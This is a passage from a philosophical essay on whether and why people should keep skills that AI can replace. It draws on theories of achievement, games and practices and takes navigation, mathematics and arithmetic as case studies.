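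If that is right, an AI that cares about people has a reason to preserve climbing even if no one needs to reach the top. Better AI would not weaken this reason in the same way it weakens the case for reserve skills, because a faster helicopter does not make the climb less valuable. It is less clear which skills this reason covers.

### What the climber has and the passenger lacks

Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product can be worthless, like crossing the finish line of a marathon. The competence requirement excludes people who are hopelessly confused about what they are doing, but it allows for luck, such as the luck that helped in developing penicillin. Difficulty depends on the person. In Bradford's example, tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, though not for most adults.

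Bradford uses perfectionism, the theory that people flourish by exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings, to explain why difficulty is good. Reason is the usual example of such a capacity. She adds the will, which Ferdman also counts as a core capacity and which people exercise heavily whenever they do something hard.

This account protects any skill that takes sustained effort and some understanding, including running marathons, growing bonsai trees, subsistence farming and raising a family. It gives little protection to skills that are easy once people have them. Learning to drive is an achievement, for example, but routine driving is not. The account also doesn't support Russell's example of a machine that refuses to tie an adult's shoelaces. The skill this preserves has almost no value by this measure, so the machine would need a different reason to refuse.

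Thomas Hurka, another perfectionist, offers a rough way of comparing skills in *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers by him and Tasioulas. He starts from Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which could give people all the pleasure of climbing Everest by stimulating their brains. Hurka thinks people on the machine would lack a rational connection to reality. They would lack knowledge, because their beliefs would not fit the world, and achievement, because they would never make the world fit their goals.

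In Hurka's model, each goal that a person achieves without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are therefore worth seven units. If a climber reaches the summit by setting up two camps, each of which requires two smaller tasks, the four tasks are worth one unit each, the camps three each and the summit seven, for a total of 17. A passenger who reaches the summit without these steps earns one unit. Hurka calls the model artificial but illustrative, and would add value for variety, precision, and goals that extend over more objects or a longer time.

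In the model, handing over the smallest steps can also take away most of an achievement, even when the person keeps the important ones. If an AI does the four smallest tasks and the climber does the rest, the climber is left with five units out of 17. However, the climber might use the time saved to attempt something bigger, which could make up the difference.

Hurka and Bradford would probably disagree about laundry, which Appiah listed among the losses few people regret. Washing clothes on a washboard is hard, so Bradford accepts that it is an achievement but says that people usually have better ones to pursue. Hurka would rate it low because he doubts that achievements made up of the same repeated step have much value. He finds brute strength harder to explain, and leaves open why people value it in boxing and weightlifting but not in pie-eating contests. His account therefore defends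 surgery, architecture and chess better than it defends heavy manual work, while Bradford's covers all of them.

### Games and useless goals

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By this definition, someone who climbs a mountain when a helicopter is available is playing a game. Every game has a goal that people could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway by hand. Players accept those rules willingly because there would be no game without them, whereas a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game.

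If playing a game means choosing to face an unnecessary obstacle, AI lets people turn almost any job into a game, because once a machine can do the work, nobody has to do it by hand. Suits imagined a utopia where people could order houses by telepathy, but one character took up carpentry because it required more skill. He thought game-playing would be everyone's main occupation there, and that it was the supreme good.

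Hurka defends only the weaker claim that playing good games is one good among several. A good game is difficult, and someone who plays it for its own sake also loves the difficulty, which Hurka counts as a further good. A professional golfer who cares only about the money still gets the good of doing something difficult, but not the good of loving the difficulty.

Suits's definition of a game doesn't by itself give a reason to preserve any skill, since rock, paper, scissors is a game too. Combined with Hurka's account of value, it gives a reason to preserve demanding skills that people still want to exercise when they don't have to. It gives a much weaker reason to preserve skills that people practiced only from need, however difficult those skills were.

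How good people need to be at a skill depends on whether its value lies in achievement. In his reply to Hurka, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both achievement and play, and notes that people can find both outside games. If play is what matters, someone who plays the piano badly and enjoys it already has most of the value, and an AI would have little reason to encourage them to practise scales.

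### Goods that only players know

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue*, describes teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn it but badly wants candy. The teacher gives the child candy for playing and more for winning, and always makes winning difficult but possible. While candy is the only motive, the child has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually care about the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for, at which point cheating would harm only the child.

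MacIntyre calls candy, money and prestige external goods because people can always get them some other way. The internal goods of chess are available only through chess or a game very like it. He calls an activity a practice if it is complex and cooperative, and if people realize its internal goods by trying to meet its own standards of excellence. He counts chess, farming, architecture and physics as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips.

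The theory therefore gives more reason to preserve whole activities than the techniques within them. Farmers could stop planting turnips by hand without ending the practice of farming, as long as they still did enough of the work to learn what good farming is. If an AI ran the farm, the practice would end there even though the farm still produced turnips. The theory gives no reason to preserve a skill that someone exercises alone unless a community forms around it.

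*Missing the point?* (2026) applies MacIntyre's distinction to students who use AI uncritically. They may still get the degree, which is an external good, but they miss the disciplined inquiry and the judgement that come from doing the work. Yao would regret the lost judgement because people need it to answer for what they delegate. On MacIntyre's view, the students would have lost something even if they never had to answer for anything.

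Bricklayers might object that MacIntyre was wrong to say bricklaying isn't a practice, and his own theory makes the objection hard to dismiss. He holds that people without experience of an activity can't judge its internal goods. That makes practitioners the best judges of whether a practice is worth preserving, even though they aren't impartial.

### Would any hard pastime do?

Difficulty seems a poor guide to what to preserve, because it is so easy to find. Suppose a woman has played the violin for thirty years, and an AI designs a game for her. The game has more levels of subordinate goals than the violin, involves more varied tasks, demands finer precision, and is always just within her reach. On Hurka's model she would gain by switching, at least once she had mastered the game. If everyone accepted such an offer, every inherited skill could disappear while total achievement went up.

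C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher of games, complained that difficulty is a commonplace value. Hurka (2022) found this a puzzling reason to reject the achievement view, and he has a point, since a common value is still a value. But a benefit that any pastime can supply is no reason to choose one particular skill to save. In *Defending Games*, Nguyen holds that the struggle against obstacles can be valuable in several ways, including for the aesthetic experiences it offers. Those experiences narrow the range of substitutes a little, because golf doesn't offer the beauty of a chess combination.

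The objection is partly correct. If many skills serve equally well, people don't have to keep them all, which helps an AI that has to limit practice time. The violinist still has a reason to stay with the violin, since switching would mean years as a beginner. But the reason to teach her granddaughter the violin instead of the new game has to be a different one.

Tradition could help make a skill valuable for its own sake. Hurka wonders whether people value boxing and weightlifting, but not pie-eating, because those sports are old enough to have traditions. A violinist can measure herself against earlier violinists who played the same pieces, whereas a game designed last week has no earlier masters. People can always invent another hard game, but they may be unable to revive a tradition once nobody carries it on. This may be one of the better reasons to preserve Polynesian wayfinding, the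 art of crossing the ocean by stars and swells. Still, a new game could acquire a tradition over time, and an activity can be old without being good, as cockfighting is.

Skills can also become part of who people are, as baking was for Appiah's Boston bakers. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes Kirwin Hampshire, who ties learning mathematics to discovery and creation and describes AI's recent successes as a profound spiritual crisis. Preserving the skill would not help Hampshire much, because Hampshire can do as much mathematics as before but has lost the prospect of being the one who discovers things. Identity is therefore a reason to preserve a skill only when it rests on doing the work and would survive the person no longer being needed. Identity is also mainly a reason to let skills go slowly, since children who never acquire a skill will build their identities on something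 else.

The most direct reply to the objection is that games lack contact with real problems. Hurka borrows Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. If the city survives because of that work, the life seems better in itself than if the city had been destroyed. Hurka concludes that achieving a good goal has extra intrinsic value, which is why people should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A designed game can't replace medicine, farming or politics in this respect, however hard it is.

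But this value depends on people's work making a difference. Hurka points out that if people could cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still go through the procedures of medicine as a game, but they would not be curing anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. An AI could restore that value only by withholding the button, and nobody should want it to leave patients ill so that doctors could have achievements. Hurka compares this to compassion for real pain, which G. E. Moore thought a great good but which the best possible world could not contain.

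One argument for preserving medical skill is that it solves real problems, but this applies only while doctors still add something to what the AI does. After that, the choice between preserving medical skill and preserving skill at the violin or a designed game depends on how valuable each is for its own sake.

### When nobody needs the skill

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where people's efforts serve no practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work, which Bostrom thinks a better culture of leisure could make up for. Deep redundancy extends to self-improvement, because nanobots could train people's bodies while they slept and an AI could edit new skills into their brains without study.

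In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. One of his remedies is artificial purpose. People would adopt a goal that includes limits on how they may reach it, as golfers do when they agree to use a club. This is very close to what Suits proposed for his utopia, so it faces the same objection that any sufficiently engaging goal would do.

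Bostrom also thinks that people in such a world could have intense pleasure and a rich appreciation of beauty. According to Hammerton, Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might make a life meaningful even if the person produces nothing of value, whereas Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning requires people to produce something of value. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh these goods against a loss of meaning. If appreciation is enough, people could give up composing music and keep only the ability to follow it. But MacIntyre's point about experience applies here too, since people who have never tried to play a fugue may miss some of what is good in it.

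Chess is the best-known case of a skill that people kept practising after machines surpassed them. Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, and people went on competing against each other. On Bradford's account, the skill could keep its value because a program that plays better doesn't make it easier for one person to beat another. But nobody ever needed the result of a chess game, so chess is weak evidence about skills that people valued for their products.

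Mental calculation is closer to those skills than chess is, and it has fared less well. Noahpinion describes the writer's great-uncle, who could often multiply large numbers in his head faster than the writer could with a calculator. Employers once prized this ability, but it is now a curiosity, although it is as difficult as ever. Perhaps it declined because employers had wanted only the answers, while chess already had clubs, rivals and a record of great games. This would fit MacIntyre's theory, but two cases can't confirm it.

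Bradford's examples are more encouraging. People bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily get better bread and beer, so work that people once did out of need can become something they choose to do. She takes such hobbies as evidence that people find difficulty worthwhile in itself, but they may simply enjoy baking. A perfectionist needs difficulty to have value apart from the pleasure it brings, and a hobby's popularity can't show that.

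### What mathematicians want to keep

Mathematics is a harder test than chess because its results matter to science and mathematicians care about finding them. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

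The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. An AI can produce the solution without either benefit. The signatories warn that unless mathematicians are willing to take up the AI's ideas and teach them to others, understanding will no longer pass from person to person.

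The goal of helping people understand mathematics is not a reaction to AI. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes William Thurston, an earlier mathematician who measured success by whether the work helps people understand mathematics and think more clearly about it.

Hurka's account of knowledge supports the medallists. It works like his account of achievement, except that each item gains a unit for every other item it explains. Someone who knows only that seven theorems are true has seven units, but would have 17 if they also saw how one of the theorems explains two others, each of which explains two more. Competition from AI also reduces the value of understanding less than that of discovery, because a person can understand a theorem just as well when an AI proved it first.

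If an AI can explain its proofs well enough, people may reach the same understanding with less work and without the old skills. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that repeating this with nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which is 6 for cubes. He got no proof, but when he later studied difference sequences, he understood them much better because of this work. Gowers says the story is partly a reconstruction, and a good explanation from an AI might have taught him as much. Still, the story fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation of why programmers learned more without AI.

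Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others mainly want to solve problems. AI threatens the second group more. His own research group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. The success of language models removed one of the group's main motivations, but he still considers the study valuable. That is one person's testimony that intellectual work can keep its value after losing a purpose, though he also hoped the work would be useful and had already put years into it.

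It is also difficult to say what the understanding consists of. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard for understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. If a community can understand a proof that none of its members understands completely, counting the individuals who have the skill won't show whether the community still has it.

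Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, expects AI to soon surpass people at most or all of mathematics. He thinks human understanding could still deepen, but that it will plausibly stall if academic institutions don't adapt. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest that institutions could adapt by relying more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring and training mathematicians. Papers are no longer good evidence of ability when an AI can write a decent one within an hour.

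Mathematicians may also need something like the rules of a game. In *Requiem for a Field?*, Woit doubts that mathematical competition will survive as chess competition has. Chess players still compete unaided, but mathematics could come to resemble a kind of chess in which everyone uses a program and some don't admit it. To keep solving problems themselves, mathematicians might have to reserve some problems or occasions for unaided work and accept that an AI could finish sooner.

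### Having a skill or having the chance to learn it

An AI that took the intrinsic value of skills seriously might try to ensure that people have certain skills, or only that they keep a real opportunity to acquire them. The opportunity alone would be useless for a reserve skill in a sudden outage, but it may be most of what people are owed when a skill is valued for its own sake.

One reason is that the theories value using a skill much more than having it. Suppose the brain editing in *Deep Utopia* made everyone a skilled violinist overnight. Those who never played would have gained almost nothing by Bradford's or Hurka's account. Those who did play would achieve something only if they tried pieces they still found hard.

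Another reason is that compulsion destroys part of the value. Suits's farmer is not playing, because he would use the harvester if he could. An AI that hid the helicopter would put climbers in the farmer's position. They would still face the difficulty, but many would no longer be choosing it, so they would lose the second good that Hurka finds in games. Valuing skills for their own sake therefore gives an AI much less reason to withhold requested help than Russell's argument does. The AI can offer the helicopter and also tell climbers where the path starts.

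Perfectionists could ask for more than opportunity. If exercising reason and the will is good for people whether or not they want to, then someone who never does anything difficult has a worse life, and the AI has some reason to encourage them. But given the substitution objection, it could insist at most that each person have some demanding skill, and it would have no grounds for choosing which.

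A real opportunity to learn a skill takes more than permission and access to lessons. If MacIntyre is right that people recognize internal goods only through experience, those who have never tried an activity can't know what they are declining. Children would need to try a range of skills for long enough to get past the dull beginning, possibly with rewards such as candy. An AI could be very good at helping them do this in games, since it can adjust its play so that a beginner finds winning hard but possible. People would also need time, equipment, company and places where nobody uses AI. If most people tried the violin seriously and preferred something else, they had a real opportunity to learn it, but that is doubtful if they never tried because a machine always offered easier entertainment.

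The opportunity also depends on other people having the skill. An AI tutor could perhaps teach violin technique after the last violinist died, but learners would have nobody to play with and no living tradition to join. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 50 demanding arts, crafts and games. If each person keeps up three they enjoy, each activity has 600 practitioners on average. But one craft could still have only two elderly practitioners and no pupils, and the next generation would soon lose the chance to learn it. The AI could look for pupils, or offer the two a salary to teach, without requiring anyone to take up the craft.

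## When a skill may be let go: navigation and arithmetic

The grounds for preserving a skill also show when people can do without it. If they would not need it after a failure, do not use it to check or govern what AI does, and would not miss it for its own sake, they have little reason to go on practising it. Turning the grounds round in this way gives five conditions for rightful loss, meaning a loss that leaves nobody with a serious complaint:

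- **Replacement:** something else reliably does what the skill used to do, or nobody needs it done any more.
- **Recovery:** if the replacement fails, people can get the skill back before the failure does serious harm.
- **Independence:** no important competence, such as the ability to check an AI's work or run one's own life, depends on practising the skill.
- **Continued practice:** people who value the skill for its own sake can still practise it.
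- **Gain:** people get something in exchange, such as time, safety or a wider choice of work.

### Which conditions are necessary

People may let a skill go only if something else does its job. If a town forgot how to purify its water and had no other way to do it, extra free time would not make up for the loss.

People need to be able to recover a skill only when its replacement could fail and the failure would be serious. Hardly anyone can still thread a film projector, but if every digital projector in a city broke, people would only lose a few evenings at the cinema. When more is at stake, quick recovery can make up for poor reliability, much as in the insurance rule for reserve skills. People can put up with a replacement that often fails if they can relearn the skill in an afternoon or have some other fallback.

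Independence is also necessary, because without it people lose something they had a reason to keep. Another activity may exercise the same competence, but anyone who relies on that possibility should be able to name one that people actually do.

Continued practice could mean that nobody stops people from practising, or that somebody provides what they need. Leaving people free to practise seems necessary unless the practice harms others. A ban on playing the violin, for example, would wrong violinists however good the recordings were. Providing what people need can't be necessary in general, since a telegraph operator who loved the work had no right to make a railway keep its wires. A duty to provide it is more plausible when a skill has a long tradition and only a few holders, because people may be unable to rebuild the tradition later.

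A gain from letting a skill go counts in favour of doing so, but it isn't required, because someone who drops a useless skill and does nothing with the free time is no worse off than before. A large enough gain might justify a loss that fails one of the other conditions, as when an AI surgeon saves so many lives that a hospital accepts having fewer doctors who can check its work. But the loss would still be real, and the hospital would have to show that the gain justified it.

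These conditions are easier for one person to meet than for a whole society. A driver who forgets how to read a map can ask someone who remembers, but once the last person who has a skill dies, there is nobody to ask. Most people may therefore be free to let a skill go even when it could not be let go by everyone.

### Finding the way around town

Crossing town, fixing a ship's position from the stars and crossing an ocean without instruments are different skills, so the claim people often make that satellite navigation has made navigation obsolete is too broad. For a driver in a city, a phone with GPS is a good replacement for knowing the streets. If it fails, the driver can follow signs or ask someone, and will usually just arrive late.

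It is harder to show that navigation is independent of other abilities. Finding one's own way exercises spatial memory, which relies on the hippocampus, a part of the brain also used to remember events. Drivers who follow directions lose knowledge of the streets, and they may also be weakening their spatial memory in general.

The best-known evidence comes from *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), which tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. In one task, drivers learned which paths of a virtual maze held objects. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had memorized a move, such as going left on seeing the pyramids, tended to go wrong, while those who had learned where the objects were relative to the landmarks could still find them.

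Drivers who had used GPS for more hours over their lives did worse on five of the 11 measures in the two mazes. The correlations were small, between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS use accounted for about 4% to 7% of the differences between drivers. The other six measures showed no clear relationship.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on one maze measure (a correlation of −0.68) and in drawing a map of the other maze (−0.52). These correlations are large, but the follow-up was unplanned and so small that the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10.

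Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use caused the decline, because heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than light users did and so probably weren't compensating for a weakness. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability in the same study. They had no clear relationship with any measure in the second maze, and drivers who rated themselves highly did slightly worse on part of the first. Equal ratings therefore don't show that heavy and light users started out equally able.

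Larger studies have not settled the question. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), 817 Americans studied a map in a phone game and then steered a boat to a series of goals. People who relied more on GPS took routes about as short as everyone else's. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) found that people who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a virtual environment, with a correlation of −0.34 among about 60 people. But their scores were not significantly related to how often they used turn-by-turn directions, and the study could not show whether dependence or poor navigation came first.

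Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and a worse self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), but not with significantly better or worse wayfinding. The wayfinding result offers limited reassurance because most of those experiments tested people while they were following the device. One experiment did test people before and after they wore GPS glasses for about three hours a week over three months, and their wayfinding did not change significantly. Miola and colleagues rated that experiment as having a high risk of bias, and 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high one.

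On this evidence, people who follow GPS probably learn less about the places they pass through. Whether they also become worse at learning new places is not yet known.

Drivers who use GPS may gain a lot in exchange for any navigation skill they lose. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed 895 drivers aged 65 or over. Those who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, against 5,500 for those who didn't. GPS use was also associated with more driving among people who did badly on a test of orientation. People who drive a lot may just be more likely to buy GPS, but if it keeps some older people driving, it protects much of their independence.

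So the usual claim that navigation skills are obsolete is true of knowing a city's streets by heart, but unproven for spatial memory. Drivers can protect their spatial memory fairly easily by switching the directions off on routes they half know. Many seem to do something like this already, since the people Topete and colleagues surveyed reported using GPS less in familiar places.

### The sextant and the Naval Academy

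Sailors who navigate by the stars use a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. From that angle, the exact time and a table of its positions, they can work out a line that the ship is somewhere on. The ship is where two or more such lines cross.

Students at the US Naval Academy learned celestial navigation for more than a century, until 1998. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), GPS could by then locate a ship to within feet, and the Navy ended all celestial training in the fleet in 2006. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, when the Navy was also rebuilding a course for enlisted sailors. An instructor quoted in Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) said the gap lasted about ten years, long enough to produce lieutenants who had never learned the skill. The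 Coast Guard Academy also dropped the subject from 2005 to 2008 and later restored it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

Nothing terrible happened during the gap in training, and in 1998 the loss must have looked justified, since GPS was accurate and the government had never switched it off. But the Navy took years to restore the training, even in peacetime and with older officers who still had the skill. If satellite navigation had failed suddenly in 2010, the fleet would have depended on those officers, and if the gap had lasted forty years, hardly any of them would have been left.

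Fear of attack was only one reason for the return. The U.S. Navy considers worn-out systems, electrical faults and satellite malfunctions more likely causes of failure than cyber threats. An electrical fault can leave a single ship without GPS even when every satellite is working.

Since then, GPS has become much less dependable at sea. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, and spoofing sends false ones that make a receiver show the wrong position. The shipping-intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, affecting 124,235 vessels, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. Much of this happens near wars. UKMTO (2025), a British office that advises merchant ships, reported interference spreading in the Persian Gulf and around the Suez Canal in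 October 2025. Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026) reports that interference disrupted more than 1,100 ships in the region on February 28, 2026, the day of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Some ships' systems showed them at airports or a nuclear power plant. In June, jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

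Interference also occurs in quieter waters. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a January 2026 incident involving seven ships on their way into Long Beach. Practical Boat Owner's *GNSS-enabled electronic devices have ‘cyber-security vulnerability’* reports that spoofing caused two groundings and a collision in 2025, at a cost of $100 million. The same article quotes Felix Metzenthin, sales director of a company that makes rescue beacons, who objects that popular interference maps often show only a temporary loss of precision. The objection is a fair reason not to read every coloured patch on a map as jamming, even though Metzenthin has products to sell, but it does not explain the groundings.

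Jamming of satellite navigation is a weaker reason to preserve skill with the sextant than to preserve other old skills. The shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz are about two miles wide, and even a good sextant fix can be off by a mile or more. Radar, landmarks and depth soundings are more useful to a captain there. The Nautical Institute's *GNSS Denial* recommends all three, along with the stars and dead reckoning, which means working out a position from speed, heading and time. The sextant is most useful when the ship's own electronics have failed in mid-ocean, far from any landmark and usually far from any jammer.

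Crews also need an oversight skill to detect spoofing. Verkkouutiset's *Yle*, a Finnish report on interference in the Baltic, explains that spoofers often shift a ship's apparent course so slightly that the crew may not notice. The crew can catch this only by fixing the ship's position another way and comparing the two. They need to learn how beforehand, because the interruptions Hunt describes typically lasted only three to four hours.

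New equipment may reduce the need for navigation skills. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using signals from communications satellites and phone masts instead of GPS. Verkkouutiset reports that several countries have gone back to old radio beacons, though shipping had dismantled many of its other backup systems.

A British government assessment cited by PortNews put the maritime cost of a seven-day satellite outage at about £1.5 billion, of which £1.31 billion would fall on ports and £183 million on shipping. Even perfect navigators could therefore avert only about an eighth of the total. Armies face a similar limit. The National reports that when a parliamentary committee asked Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, whether soldiers with maps and compasses would be effective, he said no, because some 3,000 systems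 in a brigade rely on space.

The claim that satellites had made the sextant obsolete was therefore premature for navies and for merchant officers on ocean routes. Other sailors can let the skill go. The few trained officers Appiah has in mind may be enough, if ships without a trained officer can stay close to a ship that has one.

### Hōkūleʻa and the living master

Polynesian wayfinders crossed thousands of miles of open Pacific without instruments. They steered by the direction of the swells and the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set, and they watched for birds that return to land at night. By the middle of the twentieth century, nobody in Hawaiʻi could still navigate this way.

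That loss was harmless by most of the conditions. People crossed the ocean more safely with charts, compasses and, later, satellites. If these failed, a ship's officer with a sextant would be more useful than a wayfinder. No other important competence seems to have depended on the skill, and travel became cheaper as well as safer for islanders.

But people who wanted to practise wayfinding had no one to learn from. In 1973, a group in Hawaiʻi founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society, partly to test whether early Polynesians could have reached distant islands on purpose instead of drifting there. The society built a double-hulled canoe, Hōkūleʻa, but had to look abroad for someone to guide it. Mau Piailug, from the small Micronesian island of Satawal, was one of a handful of people still trained in such a tradition. In 1976, he guided Hōkūleʻa from Hawaiʻi to Tahiti, roughly 2,500 miles, in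 about a month.

The voyage showed that the crossing was possible, but at first only Piailug could guide it. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian, studied the stars at sea and in a Honolulu planetarium, then trained with Piailug. In 1980 he guided the canoe to Tahiti and back. In 2007, three years before his death, Piailug initiated Thompson and four other Hawaiians as master navigators.

Written records might have been enough for some of this. David Lewis had described Pacific methods in *We, the Navigators* (1972), and Thompson worked out a good deal for himself. A modern group could test its guesses fairly safely with an escort boat that carried GPS. But the feel of a swell through the hull is hard to learn from a book, and people valued the method largely because it had come down from teacher to pupil, which a wholly reconstructed method would not have done. The weapons makers who rebuilt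 Fogbank from old records only needed the material to work, so a break in teaching did not matter to them in this way.

People no longer need wayfinding to reach Tahiti, but that was never a good reason to let the last masters die without pupils. Keeping a skill like this in practice has to include some effort to teach it. This need not be expensive, because a few teachers and a canoe can give everyone else the chance to learn.

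### What calculators did to arithmetic

Arithmetic also consists of separate skills. Besides long division and number sense, it includes mental estimation (the narrower skill of working out a rough answer in one's head) and the recall of number facts, such as 7 × 8 = 56.

Calculators have been in classrooms for half a century, so arithmetic is one of the few skills for which researchers can compare many groups of learners with and without a machine. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of pre-college pupils. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills and liked mathematics more, and average pupils often improved those skills. In fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back, perhaps because many pupils are learning the main written procedures at that age. A later synthesis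 by Smith found no significant difference in overall achievement in that grade, so this exception is uncertain.

Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of calculator use. When pupils used calculators both in lessons and in the test, they got better at calculation and problem solving. When they had calculators in lessons but not in the test, the results were mixed, though calculators did not hinder the development of either skill. The NCM, a Swedish centre for mathematics education, describes a broader review by Jamaal Young, who combined three decades of meta-analyses. Of the classroom technologies Young considered, those that did the computation for pupils had the largest effect on achievement.

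These results favour calculators, but they are easy to overinterpret. Pupils who score higher when allowed a calculator in the test may have learned more, or the calculator alone may explain the difference. The classes in these studies also typically added calculators to lessons that still taught written arithmetic. The studies therefore show that pupils can use calculators without losing the skill if they also practise it, but not what would happen if a school stopped teaching it.

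### Number facts and algebra

One reason to keep teaching arithmetic is that algebra may depend on it. To factor x² + 7x + 12, a pupil has to find two numbers that add to 7 and multiply to 12. A pupil who knows the multiplication table sees 3 and 4 almost at once and writes (x + 3)(x + 4). One who doesn't must try one pair after another, and may lose track of why they wanted the numbers.

*Early Predictors of High School Mathematics Achievement* (Siegler and colleagues, 2012) reports that British and American children who knew more about fractions and division at about age ten did better at algebra, and at mathematics in general, five or six years later. This held after the researchers adjusted for the children's other mathematical knowledge, general intelligence, working memory, and family income and education. But this is still a correlation, and children who master division early may have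 had better teachers or more patience, so drilling division might not give other children the same advantage.

An AI can factor the expression too, so this argument is a reason to preserve number facts only to the extent that people have reason to learn algebra. But number facts take little time to maintain once learned, and they also help with estimation.

### Long division, estimation and number sense

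Long division easily meets the conditions of replacement and recovery. Calculators are cheap, many are solar-powered, and they don't depend on a shared signal that someone could jam. An adult who needed the procedure again could probably relearn it from a book in a weekend. Appiah counts long division as drudgery, and few adults would disagree.

Long division may not be independent of other skills, because the procedure also teaches some mathematics. When a pupil divides 1 by 7, each step leaves a remainder between 1 and 6. Within six steps a remainder must repeat, and from there the digits repeat too (0.142857142857…). A calculator shows the digits but not why they have to repeat. Pupils later use almost the same layout to divide one algebraic expression by another.

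A few short examples would teach this as well as pages of exercises. The claim that the skill is obsolete therefore holds for adults, and for the goal of dividing large numbers quickly and accurately on paper. It doesn't hold for children first learning the method, unless their school has another way to teach place value and remainders. Siegler and colleagues' result is a reason to test that substitute before dropping division altogether.

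Mental estimation is different, because people use it to check the machine's output. Someone who multiplies 48 by 21 can round to 50 × 20 and expect about 1,000. If the screen shows 10,080, they know they probably typed an extra zero. A calculator can't replace this skill, because it correctly multiplies whatever numbers are entered, including mistyped ones.

Better AI would catch many such slips, but estimation also helps people understand what others offer them. Suppose a lender charges 2% a month and a borrower thinks this is low. Twelve times two is 24, so the loan costs at least 24% a year, or about 27% if the lender charges interest on the interest. A borrower who can multiply two by twelve in their head knows to ask questions before signing. An AI adviser could also point out the yearly rate, but a borrower who couldn't estimate it couldn't tell whether the adviser was acting in their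 interest.

So estimation fails the independence condition, and calculators have not made it obsolete. Teaching long division won't necessarily preserve it. The children in the Kolkata markets were excellent at mental sums but mostly poor at written division, so schools would do better to have pupils practise estimation directly.

Number sense can't really become obsolete, because it consists in a person noticing that something is wrong, and no machine does this for them the way a calculator does division. A particular way of acquiring number sense might become obsolete, however.

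### Slide rules, Morse code and Linotype

Engineers once got much of their practice in estimation from the slide rule, a pair of sliding scales marked so that adding two lengths multiplies two numbers. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides one scale to the 2 on the other and reads 6 opposite the 3. The rule gives the same reading for 20 × 300, so the user has to work out that the answer is 6,000. Pocket calculators supply the zeros, and Appiah recalls that some engineers worried number sense would fade. They were right to distinguish that loss from the loss of skill with the scales. Nobody needs the scales now that calculators have completely replaced them, but engineers still need to practise judging how big an answer should be, and they have to get that practice some other way.

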